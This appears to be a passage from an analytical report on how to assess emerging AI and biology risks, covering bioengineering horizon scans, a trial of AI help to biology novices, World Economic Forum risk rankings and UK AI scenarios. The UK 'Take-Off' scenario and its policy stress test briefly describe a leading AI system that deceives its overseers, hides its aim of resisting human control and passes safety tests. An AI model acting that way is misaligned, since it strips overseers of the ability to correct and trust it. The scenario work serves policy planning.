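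Every participant then privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The organisers handed out the list in three orders so that tired scorers would not all reach the same issues last. They converted the scores to ranks and shortlisted 35 issues. They also asked participants whether they had heard of each issue, and considered it too familiar if more than 55% had. Participants could argue to keep an issue that was about to be dropped, and they saved one.

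Before the workshop, each participant researched four or five of the shortlisted issues, never their own. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland explain in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* that organisers usually assign each issue to non-experts, who should have fewer preconceptions about it. The experts can still add what they know in the discussion. The organisers don't reveal who submitted each issue, which makes the issues easier to criticise.

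At the workshop, the group discussed the issues one at a time and scored each again after its discussion. The 15 issues with the best median ranks formed the final list. The repeated, anonymous scoring comes from the Delphi method and lets people change their minds without deferring to the most forceful person in the room.

### Why the organisers use ranks

People use a scale of 1 to 1,000 very differently. In this invented example, four experts score three issues. Each expert's ranking is in brackets.

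| Issue | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Average score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot laboratories that take orders online | 520 (1) | 610 (1) | 450 (1) | 100 (3) | 420 | 1 |
| AI tools that design proteins | 500 (2) | 590 (2) | 430 (2) | 950 (1) | 618 | 2 |
| Hacked DNA databases | 480 (3) | 570 (3) | 410 (3) | 400 (2) | 465 | 3 |

Three of the four experts put robot laboratories first, yet that issue has the lowest average score. Expert D used almost the whole scale while each of the others stayed within 40 points, so D's scores alone determined the order of the averages. Using ranks instead of raw scores gives every expert the same influence.

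The organisers of the bioengineering scans dealt with the problem in another way, by converting each score to a z-score:

z = (score − the expert's average score) / the standard deviation of the expert's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out an expert's scores are. In the example, the average z-scores are 0.53 for robot laboratories, 0.27 for protein design and −0.80 for hacked databases, so the order is the same as with ranks. Z-scores keep some information about the size of the gaps between issues that ranks lose.

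Median ranks can hide a hazard that only one expert knows about. Expert D may have given protein design 950 because she alone knew of a serious danger, but her score affects the median no more than a slight preference would. The discussion and the right to save an issue give her a chance to persuade the others. Dropping these steps to shorten the process would make the scan more likely to miss a hazard.

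### The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied the procedure with British and American experts. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated it with a larger panel and a broader definition of the field. Both papers appeared in *eLife*.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
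|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27, from two countries | 38, from six continents |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the short list | 34 | 41 |
| Issues on the final list | 20 | 20 |
| Most relevant within 5 years | 5 | 5 |
| Most relevant in 5–10 years | 10 | 9 |
| Most relevant after 10 years | 5 | 6 |

In 2017, the panel chose two issues that clearly combined biology with AI or automation, and expected both to matter in 5–10 years. The first was automated biological design. The panel expected AI software to plan and analyse experiments while technicians or robots carried them out, which would reduce the specialist skills needed. The second was the security of automated laboratories, where an attacker who tampered with digital DNA sequences might cause researchers to unknowingly make a harmful organism.

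The 2020 panel chose three such issues and expected two of them to matter within five years. One was "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask why a customer wants an experiment done. The other was protein design, which machine learning was making easier and which could lead to new medicines or toxic agents. The panel put the third issue, the use of AI and cloud computing to analyse human genomes, in the 5–10 year band, mainly because of concerns about privacy and ethics.

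The time bands are rough estimates. In 2017, the panel expected reusable technologies for fighting new pandemics to become most relevant more than ten years later, but within three years developers were adapting vaccine technologies from influenza, SARS and Ebola to COVID-19.

The experts also agreed less than a single list of 20 issues suggests. In the first round of the 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues measured a Kendall's W of 0.15, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They call this "substantial" and stress that it was statistically significant, which shows only that the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance. The median correlation between two experts' rankings was a weak 0.11.

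In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. If the second scoring had been unrelated to the first, the expected number would have been about 10, because the short list had 41 issues. Kemp and colleagues take this turnover as evidence that discussion changed people's minds. Either discussion overturned the first ranking almost completely, or the order within the short list was mostly noise. In both cases, some issues eliminated in the first round might have done well at the workshop. Organisers could check this by adding a few eliminated issues, chosen at random, to the short list.

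### Newer scans of AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has begun a series of scans devoted to AI and the life sciences. The first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), looked three years ahead and drew on published studies and consultations in late 2025 with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. NTI plans a new scan every six months, according to its *Risky Business*. That seems a much better interval for AI than the three years Kemp and colleagues intended to leave between their scans.

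The bioengineering panels did open scanning, while NTI mostly does directed scanning of issues it already knows about. A directed scan is less likely to find something completely unexpected, but an official can use it to see what has changed since the last edition.

The second edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that protein design has progressed steadily and that AI coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology. It reports bigger changes in policy, including the first serious bipartisan bill in the United States to require DNA synthesis screening. The bill would make companies that produce DNA to order check what their customers are requesting.

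Teran adds that the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, which may not be enough. AI tools could soon design harmful agents whose sequences match none of these, so companies would also need to check what a sequence does. The 2017 panel had raised a similar problem with official lists of dangerous organisms, arguing that the danger lies in an organism's properties, not its name. The panel placed that issue more than ten years away, but a closely related weakness became a practical question about the bill after nine.

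Sutherland's latest panel also chose three issues that build on AI: small AI models for remote sensors, low-power optical chips, and digital twins. The panel saw these largely as opportunities for monitoring nature, with some concern about energy use and unpredictable decisions. Its scan is of little use as a list of AI hazards.

### The mirror-life warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror cell would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and antibiotics work partly by fitting the shapes of a microbe's molecules, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium.

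In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal Science and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group at first doubted that the risk was serious but became alarmed as it worked through the evidence.

The specialists' warning about mirror life does not appear to have started with a formal scan. Neither bioengineering panel put mirror life on its final list. The 2017 panel left out xenobiology, the attempt to build life with unfamiliar chemistry, which Wintle and colleagues give as an example of a subject that seemed too improbable, difficult or distant. Mirror life would probably have counted as xenobiology. Sutherland's panel chose mirror life in September 2025, nine months after the warning, and SAEGE's European scan listed it in October 2026. Sutherland's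 organisers normally remove issues that an earlier edition covered, so their previous 16 lists had probably not included it. Some less prominent scan may have mentioned it before 2024.

The 2017 decision was understandable. Even now, according to Sutherland and colleagues, nobody has made mirror versions of the machinery a cell uses to read its genes and copy itself, and some scientists oppose limits on the research because of its possible benefits. A workshop that spends about ten minutes on each issue, as the 2020 one did, cannot settle such a question, but it could refer an improbable, potentially catastrophic subject to a few specialists for a longer look. Wintle and colleagues suggest a separate process for subjects they excluded as too far off.

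### Familiar issues and the choice of experts

Participants tend to favour well-known issues even when the organisers ask for new ones. A good chair can counter this, and so can asking participants whether they have already heard of each issue. In 2017, the organisers also told participants how specific to be. Research that could be used for good or harm was too broad, a single symposium was too narrow, and a change in the rules for a certain kind of experiment was about right. Broad subjects usually score well because they contain many smaller ones, but they are often already familiar and give officials little to act on.

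These measures had limited success. On average, 69% of the 2020 panel had heard of each issue on the final list, so a typical issue would have failed the 55% test in Sutherland's latest scan. The comparison is a little harsh, because bioengineers know more about bioengineering than the policymakers who might read the list.

Kemp and colleagues also tried secret devil's advocates. They asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and four of the pair's nine proposals reached the final list, compared with about a fifth of everyone else's. This is an easy way to make a panel consider less obvious dangers. But there were only two advocates, so their success may owe more to the people chosen than to the role.

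In 2017, the panel left out the extreme risk of a small malicious group with better access to biological tools because bioengineers already discussed it widely. Readers can easily overlook that, because the panel removed familiar issues, the final list is not a list of the most important dangers. Using it to set priorities would be a serious mistake, so ministers also need a directed scan or a risk register for known dangers.

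The choice of experts also affects the list. The 2017 panel had no members from China, which Wintle and colleagues acknowledge as a gap because China is a leader in bioengineering and much of its research is hard to find from abroad. The 2020 organisers recruited more widely, but half the panel had taken part in 2017 and most members still came from richer countries. Thirteen of the 38 could not attend the workshop, so the panel lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia just before the deciding vote. Industry and policymakers were also poorly represented.

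A panel's expertise doesn't always predict which issues it will choose. The 2017 group knew more about food, agriculture and the environment than about medicine, yet it chose mostly medical issues. Wintle and colleagues suggest this reflects the importance society places on health and the larger investment in it. A scan of AI and biology would benefit from recruiting people who build AI models, people who do laboratory work and people who investigate misuse, since each group may misjudge what the others find difficult.

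### A flagged concern in the laboratory

Several of these scans raised the possibility that AI would reduce the skill needed for dangerous biological work. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

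*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the concern with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and without human guidance.

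The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI hindered people, and the trial gave no evidence that it helped them finish.

The low success rates also made it hard to detect a benefit. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Less strict measures suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves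 less weight than the planned comparison.

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of success in the laboratory. Experts can also overestimate how well one predicts the other. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. A horizon-scanning panel could easily make a similar error when scoring the plausibility of the same danger.

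The trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Its results give reasons to expect both more and less help from newer models. In the cloning task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that better models could avoid. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching, and people who used AI more were not more successful at growing cells. A model that only writes better text may do little to help with learning hand movements or growing cells.

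Automation could change this. The 2017 panel imagined robots doing the laboratory work, and the 2020 panel worried about laboratories that accept orders from strangers. A novice who could order work from an automated laboratory would need less of the manual skill that the trial tested, so checks on these laboratories' customers still make sense despite the trial's result. The trial provides a baseline for mid-2025, and only a repeat with newer models, and ideally some automated equipment, would show how much has changed. The repeat would also need more participants or easier tasks to detect a real improvement.

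### When publishing a finding is itself a risk

The organisers of these scans look for issues that are new, plausible and important. When an issue is a way of causing harm, those qualities are also reasons to be careful about publishing it. In the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers replaced one issue because it raised ethical concerns. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication before approving it.

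Secrecy can also do harm. Wintle and colleagues' guide to the method describes how a government might keep quiet about a suspected virus in oysters to protect trade, and so delay the response. Outsiders also can't correct a secret warning if it is mistaken, or check later whether the panel was right.

The case for discussing mirror life openly was fairly strong, because nobody could yet build a mirror cell and researchers around the world needed to be persuaded not to try. The case is much weaker for a method that somebody could use today. A panel could publish the general concern about such a method and give the details only to officials who can act on them. It should also keep a dated record of what it withheld, so that someone with clearance can later check the warning against what happened.

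## The World Economic Forum's ranking of misinformation and AI risks

The bioengineering scans relied on a few dozen specialists who discussed each issue before the final vote. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, instead sends a questionnaire to a much larger group for its Global Risks Report, published every year since 2006. When misinformation ranked first in the 2024 edition, Commercial Risk ran the headline *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF’s global risk list as elections loom*, although the survey option that ranked first didn't mention AI.

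### How the Forum makes the ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey that ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after dropping duplicates, empty questionnaires and responses that took less than two minutes. The two-minute cutoff is low, since someone who rated all 33 risks over two periods in that time would spend less than two seconds on each rating. Only 1,105 people rated the severity of any risk, so the two-year and ten-year lists draw on fewer than the 1,302 responses used.

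The respondents come from the World Economic Forum's own network and are not a random sample of experts. In *The Global Risks Report 2024*, about 48% worked in the private sector and 10% in civil society. The Forum weights all responses equally, so a banker's view of AI counts as much as an AI researcher's.

For the current-year list, each respondent picks the one risk out of 33 that they think is most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and the Forum ranks the risks by number of picks. For the two-year and ten-year lists, respondents score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the risks by average score.

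These rules can rank the same two risks in opposite orders. In this invented example, each of five people has the same views about both periods and picks the risk they score higher.

| Respondent | Score for AI | Score for pollution | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | AI |
| B | 7 | 6 | AI |
| C | 6 | 5 | AI |
| D | 1 | 5 | Pollution |
| E | 2 | 6 | Pollution |
| Result | Average 4.6 | Average 5.4 | AI wins 3 to 2 |

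AI is the most common first choice, but pollution has the higher average because D and E see little danger in AI. A risk can therefore be put first most often and still have a lower average than one that nearly everybody takes fairly seriously.

The real lists for 2026, in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), show the same reversal. AI ranked 8th and pollution 24th in the current-year count, but pollution ranked 9th and AI 30th on the two-year list. The counting rule is probably only part of the reason, because the lists also cover different periods and pollution rarely causes a sudden crisis. AI's rank in the count also depended on few people. About 50 respondents (4%) chose it, and about 40 chose cyber insecurity, which ranked one place lower.

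The Forum also surveys more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries over the next two years. Leaders in three countries ranked AI as the top risk, and those in 20 ranked it among the top five. An official who saw only AI's 30th place would have missed these national results.

### The results from 2024 to 2026

The full names of the two risks are "misinformation and disinformation" and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The table combines rankings from three editions, including the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025). The think tank IISD also reported that misinformation ranked first in 2025.

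| Edition | Misinformation, two-year list | Misinformation, ten-year list | AI, two-year list | AI, ten-year list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, took first place on the two-year list in 2026.

The Forum's press release for 2026 describes AI as "climbing" from 30th to 5th. Both ranks come from the same questionnaire and refer to different future periods, so the difference doesn't show that concern has grown over time. AI's position has hardly changed from one edition to the next, while the time horizon of the best AI models doubled five or six times between the surveys for the 2024 and 2026 editions, on METR's trend since 2023. Because ranks are relative, respondents may have become more worried about AI without its position changing,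 if they also became more worried about other risks.

AI's two ranks may differ because respondents expect much more powerful systems in ten years, or because they think serious harm is unlikely before then. The Forum asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which doesn't make clear whether respondents should score a terrible but improbable event lower. The Forum says respondents may also see AI as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If so, 30th place understates how much they worry about AI in the near term.

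AI's 5th place is also hard to interpret because the category is broad. The Forum's chapter on AI covers unemployment, loss of purpose, military accidents and loss of control over AI systems. A labour ministry and a defence ministry could cite the same rank to support very different policies.

### What AI had to do with the misinformation ranking

The Forum's survey for the 2024 edition used two labels for false information. For the current-year list, respondents could pick up to five of 20 possible crises, and 53% picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which came second to extreme weather at 66%. The two-year list, where misinformation came first, used the label "misinformation and disinformation", without mentioning AI.

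The World Economic Forum's press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), nevertheless described "AI-driven misinformation and disinformation" as dominating the outlook. This blurred two separate rankings, since false information of every kind came first on one list and AI-generated false information came second on another.

AI was probably still an important reason for the ranking. In an article, the World Economic Forum (2024) attributed the growing concern largely to AI's potential to flood information systems with false narratives. The Forum collected the answers between 4 September and 9 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. If respondents saw the current-year question first, its wording may also have made them think of AI when they scored misinformation. But the scores from 1 to 7 don't include respondents' reasons, so nobody can calculate how much AI contributed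 to misinformation ranking first.

### Did synthetic media threaten the 2024 elections?

One argument for misinformation's high ranking was the timing of elections. The Forum expected nearly 4 billion people to vote over two years, in countries including the United States, India and Mexico, just as convincing fake images, audio and video were becoming easy to make. Commercial Risk reported the argument that people could create such content quickly, that it was often unlabelled, and that most people didn't know its risks. Existing economic grievances added to the danger. In the same article, Carolina Klint of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan was not surprised that misinformation ranked first, given how easy tools like ChatGPT were to use.

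Fakes may also do harm without fooling anyone. ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart* explains that people who know fakes exist may stop trusting genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape could then claim that the tape was fake.

The Forum's 2026 account of what happened is more modest. It says that deepfakes (digitally altered or invented images, audio and video) were still relatively new in the 2024 elections and have become more influential since. It lists seven countries where fabricated content appeared in recent elections, including Ireland, Pakistan and Argentina. This is good evidence that the fakes existed, but not that they changed a result. The Forum also cites a finding that 87% of people in Britain worry about deepfakes affecting elections, but this doesn't show whether deepfakes actually affect them.

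A fake can circulate widely and still change few votes:

votes changed = voters reached × share open to persuasion × share of those who switch

Suppose a fake recording reaches 2 million voters, 10% of them are open to persuasion, and 1% of that group switch from one candidate to the other. The recording changes 2,000 votes, which moves the gap between the candidates by 4,000. That would matter in a very close contest but not in most national elections. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because voters also see months of other campaigning.

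OpenAI's threat reports also suggest a limited effect, since none of the influence operations they describe reached Category 5 on the Breakout Scale until October 2026. But the company sees only part of such activity, and the scale doesn't measure votes.

The ranking could still be partly right even if no election result changed, because the Forum was also worried about unrest and loss of trust, which are harder to attribute to AI. The Forum says trust in news is falling, but people also have older reasons to distrust the media and politicians. First place in 2024 therefore looks too high given AI's effect on election results, but it is unclear whether concern about public trust justified it.

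### A category that may be too vague to rank

Misinformation usually means false information spread by mistake, and disinformation means false information spread on purpose. The Forum puts both in one category. A respondent who gives the category a 6 may be thinking of a mistaken rumour about vaccines, a foreign propaganda campaign or a fake recording of a candidate. Averaging these scores produces a rank even if the respondents had different dangers in mind.

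The Forum could ask about narrower risks, as the organisers of the bioengineering scans did. If it separated fake recordings of candidates from false health advice, for example, each would probably rank lower than the combined category.

In the Forum's favour, it publishes a definition of each risk, and its respondents broadly agree. In 2026, all the groups it surveyed, from governments to companies, saw misinformation as a key risk over the next two years. Such a broad category is good enough for choosing a subject to discuss at a meeting, but the ranking can't show an official deciding how to spend a budget which kind of false information is causing harm or through which channel.

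### Comparing the reports with actual shocks

The preprint *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihoods of risks in the 2006 to 2024 reports with historical shocks and finds a consistent mismatch in most categories. It also compares the reports' text with the survey answers and concludes that the text overemphasises economic concerns and gives too little space to environmental and social ones. The reports' choice of topics may therefore distort the message even where the survey is sound.

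An older analysis, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, reached a much more favourable result. It combined the assessments of 1,000 Forum experts with historical data in a model where one risk can trigger another. It found that the experts had forecast the aggregate probabilities of different risks almost perfectly. However, they couldn't separate the chance of a risk arising by itself from the chance of another risk triggering it. The researchers chose the model's parameters using historical data, so its good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of later events would be.

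The two findings can both be true, because experts can be right about how often a type of crisis occurs over many years and wrong about when the next one will come. The timing matters a great deal to someone preparing for a new hazard. But neither finding is strong evidence about AI, which has no long history of shocks to compare with the experts' answers.

Changes to the list of risks make the rankings harder to compare over long periods. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) found that around 20 risks disappeared or merged into others between the 2013 and 2017 editions. In 2006, the technological risks included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that technological risks have taken more of the top places since 2022, when the only technological risk in the ten-year top ten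 was a general entry for adverse technological advances. Some of the increase may therefore come from dividing technology into more categories.

The newer surveys are also harder to check. The tables in *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* show that the reports ranked risks separately by likelihood and impact until at least 2019. Respondents to the 2026 survey rated severity over two and ten years but were not asked for probabilities. If AI causes a disaster in 2027, its 30th place will look like a mistake, but nobody will be able to calculate how wrong the respondents were. The British cyber forecast to 2027 is easier to judge because it gave a probability range for each statement.

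### The recency effect

People tend to think an event is more likely when they have recently experienced one. In *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*, Debora Iannuzzi Zubler of Zurich Insurance Group describes how this affects the Forum's survey. Infectious disease fell from 6th place to 19th on the ten-year list between the 2022 and 2024 editions, as memories of the COVID-19 emergency faded, although she says the underlying risk of an epidemic had stayed fairly flat. On the two-year list, infectious disease ranked 23rd in 2024 and 27th in both 2025 and 2026.

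Zurich was a longstanding partner on earlier editions of the report, so it had no obvious reason to disparage the survey. Part of the fall could still be reasonable, since other dangers, such as war, may have become more severe and pushed disease down the list. But the end of one emergency is a poor reason to worry less about disease over the next ten years.

Pandemics followed a similar pattern before COVID-19. They ranked fourth by impact in the 2007 edition and fifth in 2008, after a period of concern about avian influenza, then dropped out of the top five through 2012. The 2009 influenza pandemic didn't return them to the top five, perhaps because it was milder than many people had feared. Respondents seem to react more to how frightening a recent event was than to whether one occurred.

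AI's ranking could swing in the same way. If the Forum kept to its usual dates, people answered the survey for the 2027 edition soon after the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A jump in AI's two-year rank could then reflect either a better understanding of the danger or fresh memories of the news. A later fall would also be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

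### The Forum's reply

The Forum answers complaints about accuracy in the preface to the 2026 edition, where it states that the report "does not offer predictions". The report presents a range of possible futures so that leaders can prevent or manage the worst of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats first place as a forecast of disaster, because a warning isn't mistaken if governments respond to it and prevent the harm.

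But Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, called the report "an early warning system" in the press release for the same edition. Even if a warning system makes no exact predictions, its users need to know how often it misses a danger and how much notice it gives. The reply also doesn't address the recency effect, because a list that drops a danger when people stop talking about it is a poor guide to prevention.

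The Forum could keep its ranking as an opinion poll and add a few questions with checkable answers. It might ask respondents for the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut off electricity to a million people by the end of 2028. In 2029, anyone could compare the responses with what had happened.

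## Scenario exercises by governments and think tanks

The harm from AI will depend on how several developments combine. For example, a powerful model that three companies control creates different problems from an equally powerful one that anybody can download. The World Economic Forum's respondents score one risk at a time, but scenario teams study these combinations. They write coherent accounts of several plausible futures, and officials then test their plans against each one.

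### How Britain built its first set

British officials quickly prepared the government's first AI scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The scenarios became public only in April 2025, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are very important to the future and have highly uncertain outcomes. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

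| Critical uncertainty | One outcome | The opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight | AI acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Access | A few big companies control the best models | Many start-ups and open-source developers have them |
| Safety | Safety measures fall behind | Safety measures keep pace |
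| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life | AI is part of many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The team used a technique known as morphological analysis, comparing every outcome with every other and discarding combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up as full narratives.

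The Office left new British policies out of the five scenarios so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies of their own. It also excluded any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought one would require government action. The set is therefore more pessimistic than a fair sample of possible futures would be.

### Checking one combination

Each combination contains ten pairs of outcomes. Rejecting one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way, and rejecting two pairs removes at most 16. The British team removed 19, so it must have rejected at least three pairs if it applied each rejection consistently.

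The Office published its experts' judgements about which outcomes went together best. The table uses a simplified version of those judgements to check a future with high capability, controlled access, low safety, high use and low cooperation.

| Pair | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, controlled access | Good | Big companies have the data and computing power |
| High capability, low safety | Good | Safety work lags behind fast progress |
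| High capability, low cooperation | Good | Powerful AI could start an arms race |
| High capability, high use | Good | Reliable systems have more uses |
| Controlled access, high use | Good | Big companies are better at reaching a mass market |
| Low safety, low cooperation | Good | Safety is harder to assure without global agreement |
| Controlled access, low safety | Doubtful | Authorities can monitor a few companies more easily |
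| Controlled access, low cooperation | Doubtful | Control over access makes cooperation easier |
| Low safety, high use | Doubtful | People prefer systems that are proven to be safe |
| High use, low cooperation | Doubtful | Cooperation helps to build public trust |

The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, gives the reasons for pairing high use with high capability and with low cooperation. The other reasons come from the 2023 workshops.

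None of the ten pairs is impossible, so the combination can be kept if the four doubtful ones can be explained. An arms race would explain all four, because rival countries would rush to use systems they control but have not made safe. The Office did not select this combination as one of its five in 2023, but one of the 2026 scenarios closely resembles it. The check can remove contradictions, but people still have to decide which of the remaining futures deserve attention.

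Checking outcomes in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. For example, high capability, open access and high safety are much less plausible all together than in pairs. High capability could coexist with open access if a cheap new method appeared, or with high safety if developers guarded their models closely. Open access could coexist with high safety if the models were weak.

### The June 2026 update

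The new set has six critical uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

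A high score is not always desirable. Distribution measures how widely companies, countries and the public share access to the best AI, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers benefit. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and two American companies dominate the market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and the leading system hides its aim of resisting human control.

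The Office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty because peer reviewers said adjustments were needed and because the old category combined AI adoption with its effect on jobs. The two differ in the Augmented Growth scenario, where adoption is high but displacement is low. The Office added this scenario to balance risks with opportunities. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes moved into Take-Off. Take-Off has a safety score of 1, down from 4 for its predecessor.

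Other changes corrected earlier assumptions. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The predecessor of Transformation Economy scored only 3 for use, which was too low for a future in which AI replaces large numbers of workers. The revised scores aren't fully consistent, since distribution is 3 in the Slow Burn narrative but 2 in the annex on changes.

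The scales cover the range the Office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 now describes AI that writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The best models could already complete tasks that take about a working week, according to reports of METR's November 2026 update. In the two middle scenarios, models complete tasks that take a month or longer. Task length would have to double about twice more to reach a month, which would happen in mid-2027 at the pace reported then.

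The slow scenarios also assume that AI remains unreliable at open-ended tasks, so they could still be right about the economy. But officials should check the capability descriptions at least once a year rather than wait another two and a half years for a new edition.

### Running a policy through two scenarios

In a stress test, officials ask how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. Suppose Britain plans to require developers to submit every new frontier model to AISI for safety testing three months before release. This policy is invented, but the conditions in the table come from the scenarios.

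| | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| What helps | Outsiders can examine open models closely | Few developers to deal with, and Britain gets limited access months before the public |
| What hinders | Many developers, and Western rules carry little weight over leading Chinese models | An American partnership controls access, and the leading system deceives its overseers |
| Likely result | Some dangerous models spread without a test | A dangerous model passes the test |
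| What to change | Test models after release too, and repair vulnerable software faster | Agree access with the United States early, and don't rely on behaviour in tests alone |

The policy fails in both futures, but for different reasons. A longer testing period might help a little in Take-Off, but it would do almost nothing about a foreign model that users can download in Open Frontier. Adding a measure to keep hospitals and power companies running when an AI system fails or attacks them would help in both, which is a good reason to start on it now, before anyone knows which future is coming.

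The exercise also gives horizon scanners a specific indicator to watch, which is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The gap is about 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and has narrowed significantly in Open Frontier. AISI estimates the gap in cyber capability at 4 to 7 months, which is much closer to Open Frontier. If the gap shrank further, officials could bring forward the measures they had planned for that scenario.

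The Office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In the other, a team adds a sudden shock to a scenario. One shock suggested in the 2023 edition is a security breach that makes a leading company's models available to everyone, which would push a world of controlled access towards Open Frontier within days.

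### The OECD's ten risks and other designs

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, announced in July 2023, had more than 65 members a year later. The group discussed desirable and undesirable futures, but it mainly produced a list of priorities. It used research, discussion and a survey of members to identify 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's summary of the group's June 2024 meeting. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which the OECD published later that year, reduced each list to ten.

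The OECD's *AI's potential futures* gives the ten risks:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between developers that put speed before safety
- AI objectives that do not match human intentions
- excessive concentration of power
- accidents and disasters in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that make it hard to hold anyone accountable
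- worse inequality

A ministry could use this list as a checklist, but it mixes harms with their causes. For example, a race between developers could lead to a badly tested system that causes a power cut, and this sequence would belong under two headings. Scenarios handle such cases better because they trace how one development leads to another. The ten policy priorities, which include clearer liability rules and bans on certain uses of AI, are easier to assign to a department.

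One member of the group suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance dramatically while familiar faults, such as made-up facts, remain. This is a useful addition because a plan for handling an AI takeover may not help an office that relies on very capable software that still makes a mistake once a week.

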